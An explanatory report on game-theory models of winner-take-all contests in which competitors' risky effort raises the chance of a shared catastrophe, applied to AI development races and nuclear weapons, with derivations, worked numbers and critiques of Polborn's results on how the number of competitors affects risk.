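# Equilibrium effort and catastrophe risk in winner-take-all contests with many players

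## What a winner-take-all contest with catastrophe risk is

A winner-take-all contest with catastrophe risk is a game theory model in which several competitors pursue a prize that only one can win. The steps that improve a competitor's chances also raise the probability of a disaster that would ruin them all. Economists and political scientists have applied such models to nuclear weapons programmes and, more recently, to the development of artificial intelligence. They study how much danger competitors accept when each follows its own interest, and how the danger changes with the number of competitors, the value of the prize and the advantage gained from recklessness.

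Two companies are developing the same kind of AI system, and each decides how much its system may do without human supervision. Looser limits make a stronger product, but beyond some unknown point they cause a disaster for both companies. Suppose that both start from limits they know to be safe, and that each has an even chance of dominating the market. If company A loosens its limits by a tenth, its chance rises to 57 percent, but this creates a 0.5 percent chance of disaster. Company B is left with a 43 percent chance of dominating the market and faces the same risk of disaster, so it has good reason to loosen its limits as well. If it does so by the same amount, both return to even odds, but the 0.5 percent risk remains. The set-up comes from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), and the numbers are only an illustration.

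Heads of real AI companies have described their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such remarks don't commit the speaker to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either man would do, but they do show that both see the problem as one of what rivals will do.

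### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A contest here is a game in which players choose their effort and one of them wins a prize. Each player's chance of winning depends on everyone's effort. A player is whoever makes the choice, such as a company, a government or an army. Effort can be money, researchers' time or, as in the example, the loosening of a safety limit. Risky effort raises both a player's chance of winning and the probability of catastrophe. A player's payoff is a number that measures how much the player values an outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the player cares about the average payoff, weighted by probability.

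The success function is the rule that turns all players' efforts into each one's probability of winning. The standard form, for N players with efforts x_1 to x_N, is

p_i = x_i^α / (x_1^α + x_2^α + … + x_N^α).

The exponent α, the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. If one player puts in 60 units and the other 40, the first wins with probability 60 percent when α is 1, 77 percent when α is 3 and 98 percent when α is 10. At α = 0 effort makes no difference, and as α grows without limit the highest effort wins for certain. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) calls α the "mass effect parameter", and *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) calls it "discriminatory power". Hirshleifer also points out that p_i can stand for a share of a divisible prize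 instead of a probability of winning all of it. The mathematics is the same for players who care only about averages.

In the survey *The theory of contests*, Corchón reports a proof by Stergios Skaperdas that this formula follows from a handful of properties. Two of these are that only the ratio of efforts matters, not the units of measurement, and that the other players' relative chances stay the same when one player leaves. Corchón doubts the second property. In a sports league, team 1 may owe its poor record to a single opponent that happens to beat it, and would overtake team 2 if that opponent stayed away. Technology races could have the same feature, so the formula is best treated as a convenient approximation.

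A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium is symmetric if every player makes the same choice. The outcome need not be good for anyone.

### The ordinary contest

Without catastrophe, the only thing that holds a player back is the cost of effort. Let the prize be worth V and let each unit of effort cost one unit, so that player i's payoff is V·p_i − x_i. A little more effort raises the chance of winning at the rate α·p_i(1 − p_i)/x_i, and the player keeps adding effort until the gain from one more unit equals its cost:

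V·α·p_i(1 − p_i)/x_i = 1.

In a symmetric equilibrium everyone wins with probability 1/N, which makes p_i(1 − p_i) equal to (N − 1)/N². Each player therefore spends αV(N − 1)/N², and all of them together spend αV(N − 1)/N. With a prize of 100 and α = 1, the results are these:

| Players | Spending of each | Total spending | Average gain of each, after spending | Highest α for which the equilibrium exists |
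|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 1.11 |

In the two-player case, a player who spends 25 against a rival who also spends 25 gains 50 − 25 = 25 on average. Spending 30 would bring 24.5, and spending 20 would bring 24.4. An agreement to spend nothing would not hold because, as Hirshleifer shows, the smallest outlay against a rival at zero raises the chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent. He adds that this depends on the ratio form. If success depends on the difference between efforts, an equilibrium in which nobody fights is possible, because a tiny lead then brings only a tiny advantage.

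As more players join, each one exerts less effort, but total effort rises. A 1 percent increase in effort adds about a quarter of a percentage point to a player's chance of winning against one rival but less than a tenth of a point against nine, so each player has less reason to exert effort. With α = 1, total spending approaches the value of the prize as the number of players grows. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* traces to Posner the stronger claim that total spending always equals the prize in equilibrium, but the figures for two and three players contradict that claim.

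Because individual effort falls as the number of equal contestants grows, Corchón concludes that an organiser who wants the most effort from each should admit exactly two. When effort is dangerous, the same result is a reason to worry about two-sided races, but only if the danger depends on what a single player does. If the danger accumulates over all players, the column of totals is more relevant, and by that measure a small field looks safer.

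The formula holds only while the decisiveness α is at most N/(N − 1). Above that limit, players bid so much against each other that the average gain turns negative, and anyone would do better to spend nothing. Perez-Castrillo and Verdier (1992), in *A General Analysis of Rent-Seeking Games*, characterised all the equilibria in which players do not randomise. Ewerhart (2014), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, found that above the limit players in a symmetric equilibrium must randomise. With two players and α = 3, each spends 60 percent of the prize's value with probability 0.79, about 14 percent of it with probability 0.14, and still smaller amounts otherwise. Nobody bids in between, because such a bid is too low to beat a high bid and larger than is worthwhile against a low one. Economists know much less about players who differ from one another, as *The Complexity of Tullock Contests*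 (2024) notes for contests in which effort brings increasing returns.

### Where the model comes from

Gordon Tullock laid the groundwork in papers of 1967 and 1980 on rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture income rather than create it, as when firms lobby for a monopoly. The 1980 paper introduced the success function with an exponent. At about the same time, economists were writing the first models of patent races. Fudenberg and Koh name Glenn Loury (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) among those who related market structure to the intensity and speed of research, using models in which each firm chooses its investment once. The two lines of work turned out to be closely related. Corchón credits Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe with deriving some versions of Tullock's formula from models of innovation tournaments and patent races, and Fan and colleagues still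 use the formula for firms that compete across several technologies at once.

In all of this work, the worst outcome for a player is to spend a great deal and lose. Polborn writes that he knows of no earlier paper on contests in which effort also changes the probability of a catastrophe, although Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race with a similar trade-off in 2016.

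### Adding catastrophe

Polborn's version needs only three payoffs. A player receives π for winning, 0 for losing safely and −1 if catastrophe strikes. The number π is the prize ratio: the gain from winning rather than losing safely, divided by the loss from catastrophe rather than losing safely. If P is the catastrophe probability, the chance given everyone's choices of an event that ruins all players, then player i's average payoff is

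(1 − P)·p_i·π − P.

A player with a prize ratio of 1 is indifferent between losing safely and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe. At a ratio of 0.1, the player needs odds of ten to one in favour of victory to accept the gamble. At 0, the player won't accept any risk of catastrophe in order to win.

One of Polborn's examples shows how hard it is to put a number on π. Physicists on the American atomic bomb project feared for a time that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, which corresponds to π = 0. He later let the work go on because the calculated probability was slightly below three in a million. Suppose the bomb raised the chance of victory by ten percentage points. A player who would stop at three in a million then has a prize ratio π of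 about 0.00003. But Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model, and he suggests that 1 percent might have been a more realistic estimate. Anyone who accepted a 1 percent risk for the same advantage must have had a π of around 0.1 or higher, more than three thousand times as large.

Loosening a limit is free in Polborn's model, so players are deterred by danger rather than by spending, as they would be in the ordinary contest. A player deciding whether to go further weighs the better odds of winning against the hazard rate, which is the chance that catastrophe strikes with the next unit of effort (or of time, in models that run over time), given that it has not struck yet. Because loosening is free, the limit on α also disappears. In the ordinary contest, a player can escape a ruinous bidding war by spending nothing.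 In Polborn's model, withdrawing saves no money, and the player still suffers the disaster if a rival causes it.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, describe the choice differently. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk but delays arrival. Caution therefore reduces a firm's chance of being first.

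The two companies from the beginning fit Polborn's payoffs with α = 3 and π = 0.1. At safe limits, each has a payoff of 0.050. When A loosens its limits by a tenth, its odds improve by a factor of 1.1³, or 1.33, which gives it the 57 percent chance of winning. Its payoff rises to 0.052, and B's falls to 0.038. If B follows and the risk of disaster stays at 0.5 percent, both end up with 0.045, which is more than B gets by holding back but less than either had at the start. A would have loosened its limits at any risk up to about 0.67 percent, even though it minds disaster ten times as much as it values victory.

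What would the players choose if they could decide together? With equal prize ratios, their payoffs add up to

(1 − P)·π − N·P,

since somebody wins whenever there is no catastrophe. The individual chances of winning have dropped out. Moving them around shifts the prize from one player to another without enlarging it, and equal recklessness does not even do that, because everyone's odds stay at 1/N. Only P is left, and the sum is highest when P is as low as possible. The jointly best choice is therefore the safest one, whatever the values of α and π. Corchón makes the parallel point about ordinary symmetric contests, where all players would be better off without the contest because they pay merely to keep the odds they already had.

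This benchmark assumes a prize of fixed size. If further progress creates value, through better medicines or higher profits, some danger may be worth accepting even without a rival. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's profits rise with its own technology, and a monopolist keeps advancing until the added risk outweighs the added profit. In such a model, competition adds only the danger beyond that point. The benchmark also counts only the players. People outside the contest who would suffer the disaster and receive none of the prize have even less reason to accept the risk.

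### Risk to oneself and risk to everyone

"Taking more risk" can mean two things in a contest, with different consequences. One is to gamble on a more variable result, as a company does when it stakes its budget on an untried design. If the gamble fails, the player bears the loss. In *Optimal Strategies in a Sequential Contest with Failures* (2026), for example, a player who exerts effort x fails with probability (x/x_max)^r, where x_max is the most effort the player can exert and r is at least 1. At half the maximum effort, a player fails half the time if r is 1 and about 6 percent of the time if r is 4. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams may skip safety precautions to move faster, but if disaster follows, only the teams that took the risk lose their benefits.

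A player may instead endanger everyone. A catastrophe then harms careful and reckless players alike, so caution protects a player only if the others are cautious too. In this report, "risky effort" always means effort that endangers everyone. The distinction matters for evidence because a person who readily gambles with their own result may behave quite differently when other people's results are also at stake.

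Even when all players share the danger, a model needs a rule for combining their separate choices into one catastrophe probability. Theorists have used three such rules. In a shared-threshold model, such as Polborn's, only the most reckless player's choice sets the probability. In a winner's-risk model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adopts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the winner's choice counts. In an independent-risk model, each player's technology can cause the catastrophe separately, so every additional competitor adds a possible source.

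## Theory: one danger threshold shared by all competitors

Polborn assumes that the technology has a critical level, ω*. Each of N players chooses how loose to make its own limits, a number x_i between 0 and a maximum x̄. A catastrophe occurs if any player's x_i reaches ω*. The players don't know ω* in advance, but they share a distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that ω* is at or below x. F is zero up to some safe level and rises after that. It stays below 1 even at x̄, so the technology may be harmless at every setting up to x̄.

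Because the critical level is the same for everyone, only the highest choice, x_max, matters for the danger. The catastrophe probability is P = F(x_max), and player i's average payoff is

[1 − F(x_max)]·p_i·π_i − F(x_max),

where p_i comes from the standard success function and each player may have its own prize ratio π_i. All players choose at once, and loosening a limit costs nothing.

These assumptions suit a hazard that lies in the technology itself. Whether a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere depends on physics and the bomb's yield, not on which country builds it. The assumptions are less suited to a disaster caused by one developer's mistake, because a developer who is behind can also make mistakes.

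The danger comes from not knowing ω*. If the players knew it, they could all stop just short of it, and nobody would want to go further, since that would mean certain ruin. Related work on public goods, where a group must reach some total of contributions to succeed, suggests the same. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* reports Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's finding that uncertainty about the required total substantially lowers a group's chance of success.

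### Why all players choose the same level

A player whose limits are tighter than the leader's can loosen them to the leader's level and raise its chance of winning without changing the probability of catastrophe. Any player that puts a positive value on winning will therefore match the leader. So in every equilibrium in which players do not randomise, all of them choose the same x, even if some mind catastrophe far more than others.

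By the same reasoning, maximal recklessness is an equilibrium for any α, any prize ratios and any F, provided that players choose simultaneously and face no direct penalty for loosening their limits. When all the others have dropped their limits, a player who shows restraint protects nobody and only lowers its own chance of winning.

What about a common level x̂ below the maximum? Moving down from it is pointless, so the only moves to consider are upward ones. A player who goes from x̂ to a higher level y wins with probability w = y^α / [(N − 1)x̂^α + y^α] instead of 1/N, and adds F(y) − F(x̂) to the danger. It stays put if, for every y above x̂,

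π_i · {[1 − F(y)]·w − [1 − F(x̂)]/N} ≤ F(y) − F(x̂).

The expression in braces and the right-hand side are the same for all players, so only π_i differs. If the player with the highest prize ratio has no reason to move, nobody does, and if that player moves, the rest follow for the reason just given. The preferences of the more cautious players therefore don't affect the equilibrium level, however many of them there are. From here on, π is the highest prize ratio in the contest.

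### When a small step pays

For a player at the common level x, a slight loosening raises the chance of winning, and that is worth [1 − F(x)]·απ(N − 1)/(N²x) per unit of x. It also raises the danger, at a cost of F′(x)·(1 + π/N) per unit. The 1 in the last bracket is the difference between losing safely and catastrophe. The π/N is the share of the prize that the player could have expected and now forfeits as well. The step does not pay if

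απ(N − 1)/(N² + Nπ) ≤ x·F′(x)/[1 − F(x)].

Polborn calls the right-hand side the survival elasticity. It equals the hazard rate multiplied by x, and it measures the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when players loosen their limits by 1 percent. In his example, moving from x = 100 to x = 101 lowers the chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.588, a fall of 2 percent, so the elasticity is 2.

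For the two companies from the introduction, with α = 3 and π = 0.1, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.071. Loosening the safe limits by a tenth created a 0.5 percent risk of disaster, so loosening them by 1 percent lowers the chance of survival by about 0.05 percent, which gives an elasticity of 0.05. That is too low to keep the companies at the safe limits. If the danger keeps growing at the same pace, the elasticity reaches 0.071 when the limits are 40 percent looser than the safe ones. At that point the risk of disaster is 2 percent, and each company's payoff has fallen from 0.050 to 0.029.

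A danger that grows more slowly makes the outcome worse. At 0.25 percent for each tenth, the companies continue until the risk reaches 4.3 percent. Above about 0.71 percent for each tenth, neither company would leave the safe zone. Polborn instead assumes that the danger sets in gradually, with a hazard rate of zero at the edge of the safe zone, so players always go at least a little beyond it.

His numerical example does without a safe zone. Risk rises in a straight line from the start, F(x) = γx, up to the maximum x̄. The survival elasticity is then γx/(1 − γx), which is simply the odds of catastrophe, P/(1 − P). The condition holds with equality at the least dangerous equilibrium, which gives

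P/(1 − P) = απ(N − 1)/(N² + Nπ).

With α = 3 and π = 0.1, the catastrophe probability is 6.7 percent for two developers, 6.1 percent for three and 2.6 percent for ten. It is zero for a single developer, who wins at any setting and so has no reason to take a risk.

The steepness γ does not appear in the result. If researchers made the technology half as dangerous at every setting, developers would choose settings twice as loose, and the catastrophe probability would stay the same unless the maximum setting prevented them from loosening that far. This follows from the assumption that danger rises in a straight line from zero, but it shows that safer technology does not necessarily make a contest safer.

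The catastrophe probability depends strongly on the prize ratio π and the decisiveness α. With two developers and α = 3, lowering π from 0.1 to 0.01 for both developers reduces the probability from 6.7 to 0.7 percent. If only one has the lower ratio, the probability stays at 6.7 percent, because the cautious developer matches the other. At π = 0.1, increasing α from 3 to 30 raises the probability from 6.7 to 42 percent.

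Polborn also shows that once α is high enough, maximal recklessness is the only equilibrium left, however little the players value victory. Suppose there are two developers and the risk at x̄ is 50 percent. At π = 0.1, the restrained equilibria disappear when α exceeds 42, a level at which a 1 percent lead wins 60 percent of the time. At π = 0.01, they disappear only when α exceeds 402, where the same lead wins 98 percent of the time. The result is correct, but when players care little about winning, it applies only to contests in which almost any lead decides the winner.

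### Why two competitors are the worst case

In most problems of shared harm, such as pollution, more participants mean more damage, because each bears less of the harm it causes. The opposite is true in Polborn's model. A player's main loss from a catastrophe is its own ruin, and that loss is no smaller when others are ruined too.

The gain from recklessness shrinks as the number of players grows, for the same reason as in the ordinary contest. The factor (N − 1)/N² falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.09 with ten, while each player's loss from a catastrophe, 1 + π/N, falls only from 1.05 to 1.01 when π is 0.1. The equilibrium becomes safer because the gain drops by almost two thirds and the loss by only 4 percent.

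The balance changes when the prize is large compared with the disaster. At π = 10, each of two players loses 6 in a catastrophe, of which 5 is the expected prize, while each of ten players loses only 2. With α = 1, the catastrophe probability is 29.4 percent for two players, 33.9 for three, 34.9 for four, 34.8 for five and 31.0 for ten. If N could take any value, the probability would peak at N = 1 + √(1 + π), which is about 4.3 here. At π = 1, two and three players are equally dangerous, and at lower values of π, two players are the most dangerous number.

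Polborn considers π below 1 a mild assumption because he thinks almost everyone would refuse an even gamble between the prize and the catastrophe. This is persuasive for human extinction, but he also applies the model to milder disasters, such as the sudden loss of most traditional jobs, and to criminal gangs that fight over a city and risk a government crackdown on all of them. A gang may well value control of the city more than it fears the crackdown, and a company might value winning more than it fears a disruption it expects to survive. In such cases, two need not be the worst number of competitors.

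The result also does not hold in every model of this kind. In the model of speed and safety by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn himself, more firms make the race riskier, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026).

### Large jumps

The condition on the survival elasticity ensures only that no player gains from a small deviation. Polborn correctly presents it as necessary for an equilibrium. But his numerical example and his proof that two players are the worst case both take the best equilibrium to be the point where the condition holds with equality, and at that point a player may still gain from a large deviation.

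For example, with ten developers, α = 3 and π = 0.1, the predicted risk is 2.6 percent, and each developer wins with probability 10 percent and has a payoff of −0.016. If one developer doubles its x, the risk doubles to 5.2 percent, but that developer's chance of winning rises to 8/(9 + 8), or 47 percent, because 2³ = 8. Its payoff rises to −0.007, so the predicted outcome is not an equilibrium.

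When α is above 1, a player's chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve as its own effort grows. The curve is steepest where the chance of winning is (α − 1)/(2α), which is one third for α = 3. Each of ten equal players has only a one-in-ten chance, so up to that point, each equal increase in a player's effort adds more to its chance than the one before. A large increase in effort may therefore be profitable even when a small one is slightly unprofitable.

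The correct figure follows from the full condition, which covers moves of every size. Write y = t·x̂, so that t is the factor by which one player raises its effort, and w = t^α/(N − 1 + t^α). With linear risk, F(x̂) = P and F(y) = tP. Putting these into the condition and collecting the terms in P gives

P/(1 − P) ≥ π(w − 1/N) / [(t − 1)(1 + πw)] for every t above 1.

As t approaches 1, the right-hand side becomes the expression for small steps. The t that makes the right-hand side largest determines the least dangerous equilibrium. For ten developers and α = 3, the maximum is 0.0354, at a jump to about 1.94 times the common level, so P is 3.4 percent. In the table comparing the results, the columns for jumps of any size are calculated here from Polborn's condition and do not appear in his paper. They assume that x̄ is high enough to allow the jumps.

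| Developers | α = 3, small steps only | α = 3, jumps of any size | α = 30, small steps only | α = 30, jumps of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 35.4% | 39.1% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 24.9% |

The result for two developers does not change, because each already wins half the time. That puts it past the steepest part of the curve, where each further step gains it less than the last. Two is also still the most dangerous number of developers throughout the table. But adding competitors reduces the danger much less than Polborn's formula implies, especially when the contest is decisive. With α = 30, going from two developers to ten lowers the catastrophe probability by about 7 percentage points, compared with 21 under the formula.

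If the danger appears all at once at a threshold instead of rising steadily, even the ranking can change. Suppose a known level is safe, exceeding it brings a single 4 percent risk, and going on to the maximum, twice the safe level, adds no further risk. Let α = 3 and π = 0.1 again. Two developers can stay at the safe level, where each has a payoff of 0.050. Jumping to the maximum would raise a developer's chance of winning to 89 percent but reduce its payoff to 0.045. With three developers, each has a payoff of 0.033 at the safe level, while jumping to the maximum gives a developer an 80 percent chance of winning and a payoff of 0.037. The safe level is then no longer an equilibrium, and all three end up at the maximum with a 4 percent risk. The same happens with four to seven developers, but with eight or more, the safe level is an equilibrium again.

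In this example the most dangerous field has between three and seven members, although π is well below 1. Smoothing the lump slightly to meet Polborn's assumption of a gradual rise does not change the comparison. His claim that two is the worst number is therefore too general. It holds in the linear cases in the table but can fail when most of the uncertainty concerns a single hazard that a player either triggers or gets past.

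### Which equilibrium to expect

All the figures so far describe the least dangerous equilibrium. With linear risk, every higher level shared by all players is also an equilibrium. If the risk at x̄ is 50 percent, two developers with α = 3 and π = 0.1 could settle at any catastrophe probability from 6.7 to 50 percent, and neither could gain by changing its level alone. The formula gives a lower bound on the danger, and showing that players will settle at that bound requires a further argument.

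Polborn borrows an idea from the theory of public goods, which everybody in a group enjoys once somebody supplies them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods whose amount depends on the smallest individual contribution. His example is a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Restraint in a contest with a shared threshold works the same way, since the least restrained player determines everyone's safety. Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply such goods much less than ordinary public goods, because nobody can rely on the others to do the work. In a correction to a diagram in that paper, Hirshleifer (1985) put the equilibrium at the upper end of the range in which the islanders are willing to match each other, which corresponds to the most restrained equilibrium in Polborn's contest.

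Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* quotes a textbook by Jack and David Hirshleifer on why players would settle at the upper end. Since the players match each other in every equilibrium, it seems plausible that they will match at the one that is best for all. Brooks replies that nothing guarantees this. His main objection to the theory is that an anxious islander could build a dyke around his own land. That objection doesn't apply here, because no player can protect itself separately from a catastrophe that ruins everyone.

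In coordination experiments, larger groups reach the best outcome less often. In the usual version, each member of a group picks a number from 1 to 7, and everybody's earnings depend on their own number and on the lowest in the group. All do best if all choose 7, but a person who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 gets the lowest payoff in the game. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, pooled the results of several such studies. By the fifth round, 86 percent of 37 pairs had reached the best equilibrium, compared with 18 percent of 27 groups of three and none of 24 groups of six or more. In 22 of those 24 larger groups, at least one person was choosing 1. Weber attributes the failures to strategic uncertainty, meaning that people may know which outcome is best and still doubt that all the others will aim for it.

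In Polborn's result, more players make the best equilibrium safer, but if contests resemble these experiments, larger groups are also less likely to reach it. Two developers who coordinate well at a 6.7 percent risk are better off than ten who could have had 3.4 percent but drift towards the maximum.

The comparison with the laboratory is imperfect in two ways that point in opposite directions. In the experiments nobody profits from choosing the lowest number, whereas in a contest the least restrained player has the best chance of the prize. Incentives that penalize low contributions seem to help. Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, report that groups coordinate better when their members bargain over the joint surplus, which can discipline those who contribute little.

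On the other hand, a player loses much less by being too cautious in Polborn's model than in the laboratory. In Weber's version of the game, a player forgoes 60 cents either by choosing 7 when somebody else chooses 1 or by choosing 1 when all the others choose 7. In the example of two developers with equilibria between 6.7 and 50 percent, a developer that keeps to the lower level while its rival goes to the maximum loses 0.025 compared with following the rival, while one that goes to the maximum while its rival stays at the lower level loses 0.43 compared with staying there too. A developer that is unsure what its rival will do therefore has good reason to choose the lower level. This makes the argument for the best equilibrium stronger when π is small than the experiments alone would suggest, at least for two players, but with many players a single misjudgement is enough to endanger all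 of them.

Polborn suggests that the difficulty disappears if players move one after another and each sees the earlier choices. He states without proof that only the best equilibrium then survives. Experiments give the general idea some support. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, people contributed in sequence, and their behaviour strongly confirmed the theory.

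For the contest, though, the claim fails in Polborn's own linear example. At the best equilibrium for two developers, each has a payoff of −0.02, which is worse than losing safely. A developer that moves first can do better by choosing x = 0. Its rival then wins with a tiny effort and almost no risk, and the first mover gets 0. When both move at once, withdrawing doesn't help, because a developer that withdraws alone still faces the 6.7 percent risk that its rival creates. Moving in sequence is thus even safer than Polborn predicts, but only because racing is worse for each developer than losing safely. The two companies that start from safe limits each expect 0.029 from their race, so neither would give it up for 0.

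### When effort is costly

Polborn briefly considers a version in which x is an investment that players must pay for, such as computing power or researchers, rather than a limit they may be able to loosen for free. Catching up with the leader then costs money, even though it still adds no danger. Players who value the prize about equally still choose the same level, and the one who values it most still determines what that level can be. A player who values the prize much less may now stay behind. If effort is expensive enough, high decisiveness no longer forces everyone to choose the maximum. Apart from these changes, Polborn expects his main results to hold.

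Costs also remove the most dangerous equilibria. In the earlier example of two developers with linear risk, α = 3 and π = 0.1, the equilibria ranged from a risk of 6.7 percent up to the maximum. If effort costs as much as the danger it creates, so that a level with a 5 percent risk costs 0.05, they lie between 3.5 and about 4.8 percent. The lower end falls because each step now adds a cost as well as a risk. The upper end falls because, once the common level carries a risk above about 4.8 percent, a developer does better to spend nothing and let its rival win. With four or more developers at the same values, no symmetric equilibrium without randomisation remains, because any level high enough to make further steps unattractive costs so much that a developer would rather drop out. Much the same happens in the ordinary contest when α exceeds its limit.

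## Theory: risk from the winner alone or from every competitor

Additional competitors make the best equilibrium safer in most versions of Polborn's contest, but they make the race riskier in the model he later published with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda. The two models differ in several ways, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. Changing only the source of the danger, while keeping the payoffs and the success function fixed, makes its effect easier to see.

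Each of N equal players chooses a risk r_i, the probability that its own technology is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. The standard success function uses r_i as player i's effort and gives its chance of winning, p_i. The payoffs are still π for winning, 0 for losing safely and −1 for catastrophe. With a shared threshold, only the highest r_i affects the chance of catastrophe. This case is Polborn's linear example again, where the odds of catastrophe in the least dangerous equilibrium are απ(N − 1)/(N² + Nπ). The derivations and figures for the other two rules are this report's own illustrations, not results from the literature.

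### When only the winner's choice counts

Suppose that a technology does harm only if its developer wins and puts it to use. Player i's average payoff is then

p_i·[(1 − r_i)·π − r_i] − (the sum of p_j·r_j over all rivals j).

Let all the rivals choose r, and let player i go slightly beyond it. Its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/(N²r) per unit of risk. Winning in place of a rival is worth (1 − r)π, the prize multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe follows. The catastrophe itself drops out of this gain, because the rival would have brought the same risk. The cost is (1 + π)/N per unit. Player i's extra risk matters only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/N, and a catastrophe then costs it the prize as well as its safety. Setting gain equal to cost gives

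r/(1 − r) = απ(N − 1)/(N(1 + π)).

Since everyone chooses r, the catastrophe probability is also r. The number of players affects r only through (N − 1)/N, which rises from one half with two players to nine tenths with ten. Adding competitors therefore raises the probability of catastrophe at every value of α and π.

With two players, α = 1 and π = 0.1, the risk is 4.3 percent and each player has a payoff of 0.004. If one player alone doubled its risk, its payoff would fall to −0.012, and if it halved its risk, to −0.004. Large changes in one player's risk, which undermined some of Polborn's figures, are not profitable here because player i's payoff, p_i·[π + r − (1 + π)r_i] − r, has a single peak. As r_i grows, each further step raises p_i by a smaller proportion and lowers the bracketed term by a larger one. The formula holds for any α.

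### When every competitor can cause the catastrophe

If each technology can fail separately, everyone survives with probability (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)…(1 − r_N). Call this S. Player i's average payoff is

S·(1 + p_i·π) − 1.

*Safety and performance with competing managers* uses this kind of payoff, but its players buy safety and performance separately, at a price per unit.

Extra effort improves player i's chance of winning as before, but the extra risk now hurts it whether it wins or loses. If it wins, it forfeits the prize too, so the cost is in proportion to 1 + π/N. Each player stops at

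r/(1 − r) = απ(N − 1)/(N² + Nπ).

This is the shared-threshold formula applied to each player separately. If each of N players takes a risk r, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − r)^N. At α = 1 and π = 0.1, increasing the number of players from two to ten lowers each player's risk from 2.3 to 0.9 percent but raises the combined risk from 4.6 to 8.5 percent.

At α = 1, the payoff again has a single peak, so no player gains from a large deviation. In more decisive contests, a player may prefer to quit, because quitting removes its own contribution to the danger. Comparing the payoffs from staying and quitting shows that the equilibrium can exist only if α is at most (N + π)/(N − 1), almost the same limit as in the ordinary contest. With two players and α = 3, for example, the formula gives each a risk of 6.7 percent and a payoff of −0.085, while quitting would give −0.067. The only symmetric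 equilibrium without randomisation is then one in which everybody chooses certain catastrophe.

Under both rules, a player who acts more cautiously lowers the danger even when all the others are reckless, so the coordination problem of the shared threshold does not arise.

### Why the effect of more competitors reverses

The table gives the catastrophe probability for α = 1 and π = 0.1. The shared-threshold column shows the least dangerous equilibrium.

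| Competitors | Shared threshold | Winner's risk | Independent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

As the number of competitors grows without limit, the shared-threshold figure falls to zero, while the others approach 8.3 and 9.5 percent.

Under winner's risk, a player's recklessness harms it only when it wins. Each of ten equal players wins a tenth of the time, so a larger field reduces the expected harm from recklessness along with the expected gain. The number of players then matters only because it changes how much extra effort raises the chance of winning. With one equal rival, 1 percent more effort raises a player's chance of winning by 0.5 percent of its current value, compared with 0.9 percent with nine rivals. The increase is smaller with few rivals because more of the extra effort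 goes to contests the player would have won anyway.

Under the other two rules, a player suffers the consequences of its recklessness even when it loses, so each player becomes more careful as the number of players grows, as in Polborn's result. If all the technologies share one threshold, the world becomes safer to the same extent. If each can fail separately, the number of sources of risk grows faster than the risk from each one shrinks.

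However, the independent-risk column depends on the strong assumption that a developer that takes no risk has no chance against a rival that takes any. If every developer instead starts with some safe strength, equal to what a risk of 2 percentage points would add, a completely careful developer wins a third of the time against a single rival that takes a 2 percent risk. Under independent risk, the catastrophe probability is then 0.7 percent for two developers, 0.4 percent for three and zero for ten, because in the larger field the gain from a little risk is too small for any developer to take it. Under winner's risk, the catastrophe probability still rises with the number of developers, from 2.4 percent for two to 3.8 percent for three and 5.7 percent for ten.

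The reversal is robust if only the winner poses a danger. If every competitor does, the direction of the effect depends on whether careful developers still have a real chance of winning.

### Which dangers fit which rule

Winner's risk suits a technology that only one competitor ever puts to use. It would fit rival designs for a single nuclear reactor, where only the winning design gets built. It also fits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, in which, as Polborn describes it, all other teams stop once one succeeds. In Polborn's own model, every competitor ends up with a product. For AI, the assumption is reasonable if the first advanced system gives its owner the power to stop the other competitors, but much less so if several companies sell similar systems at the same time.

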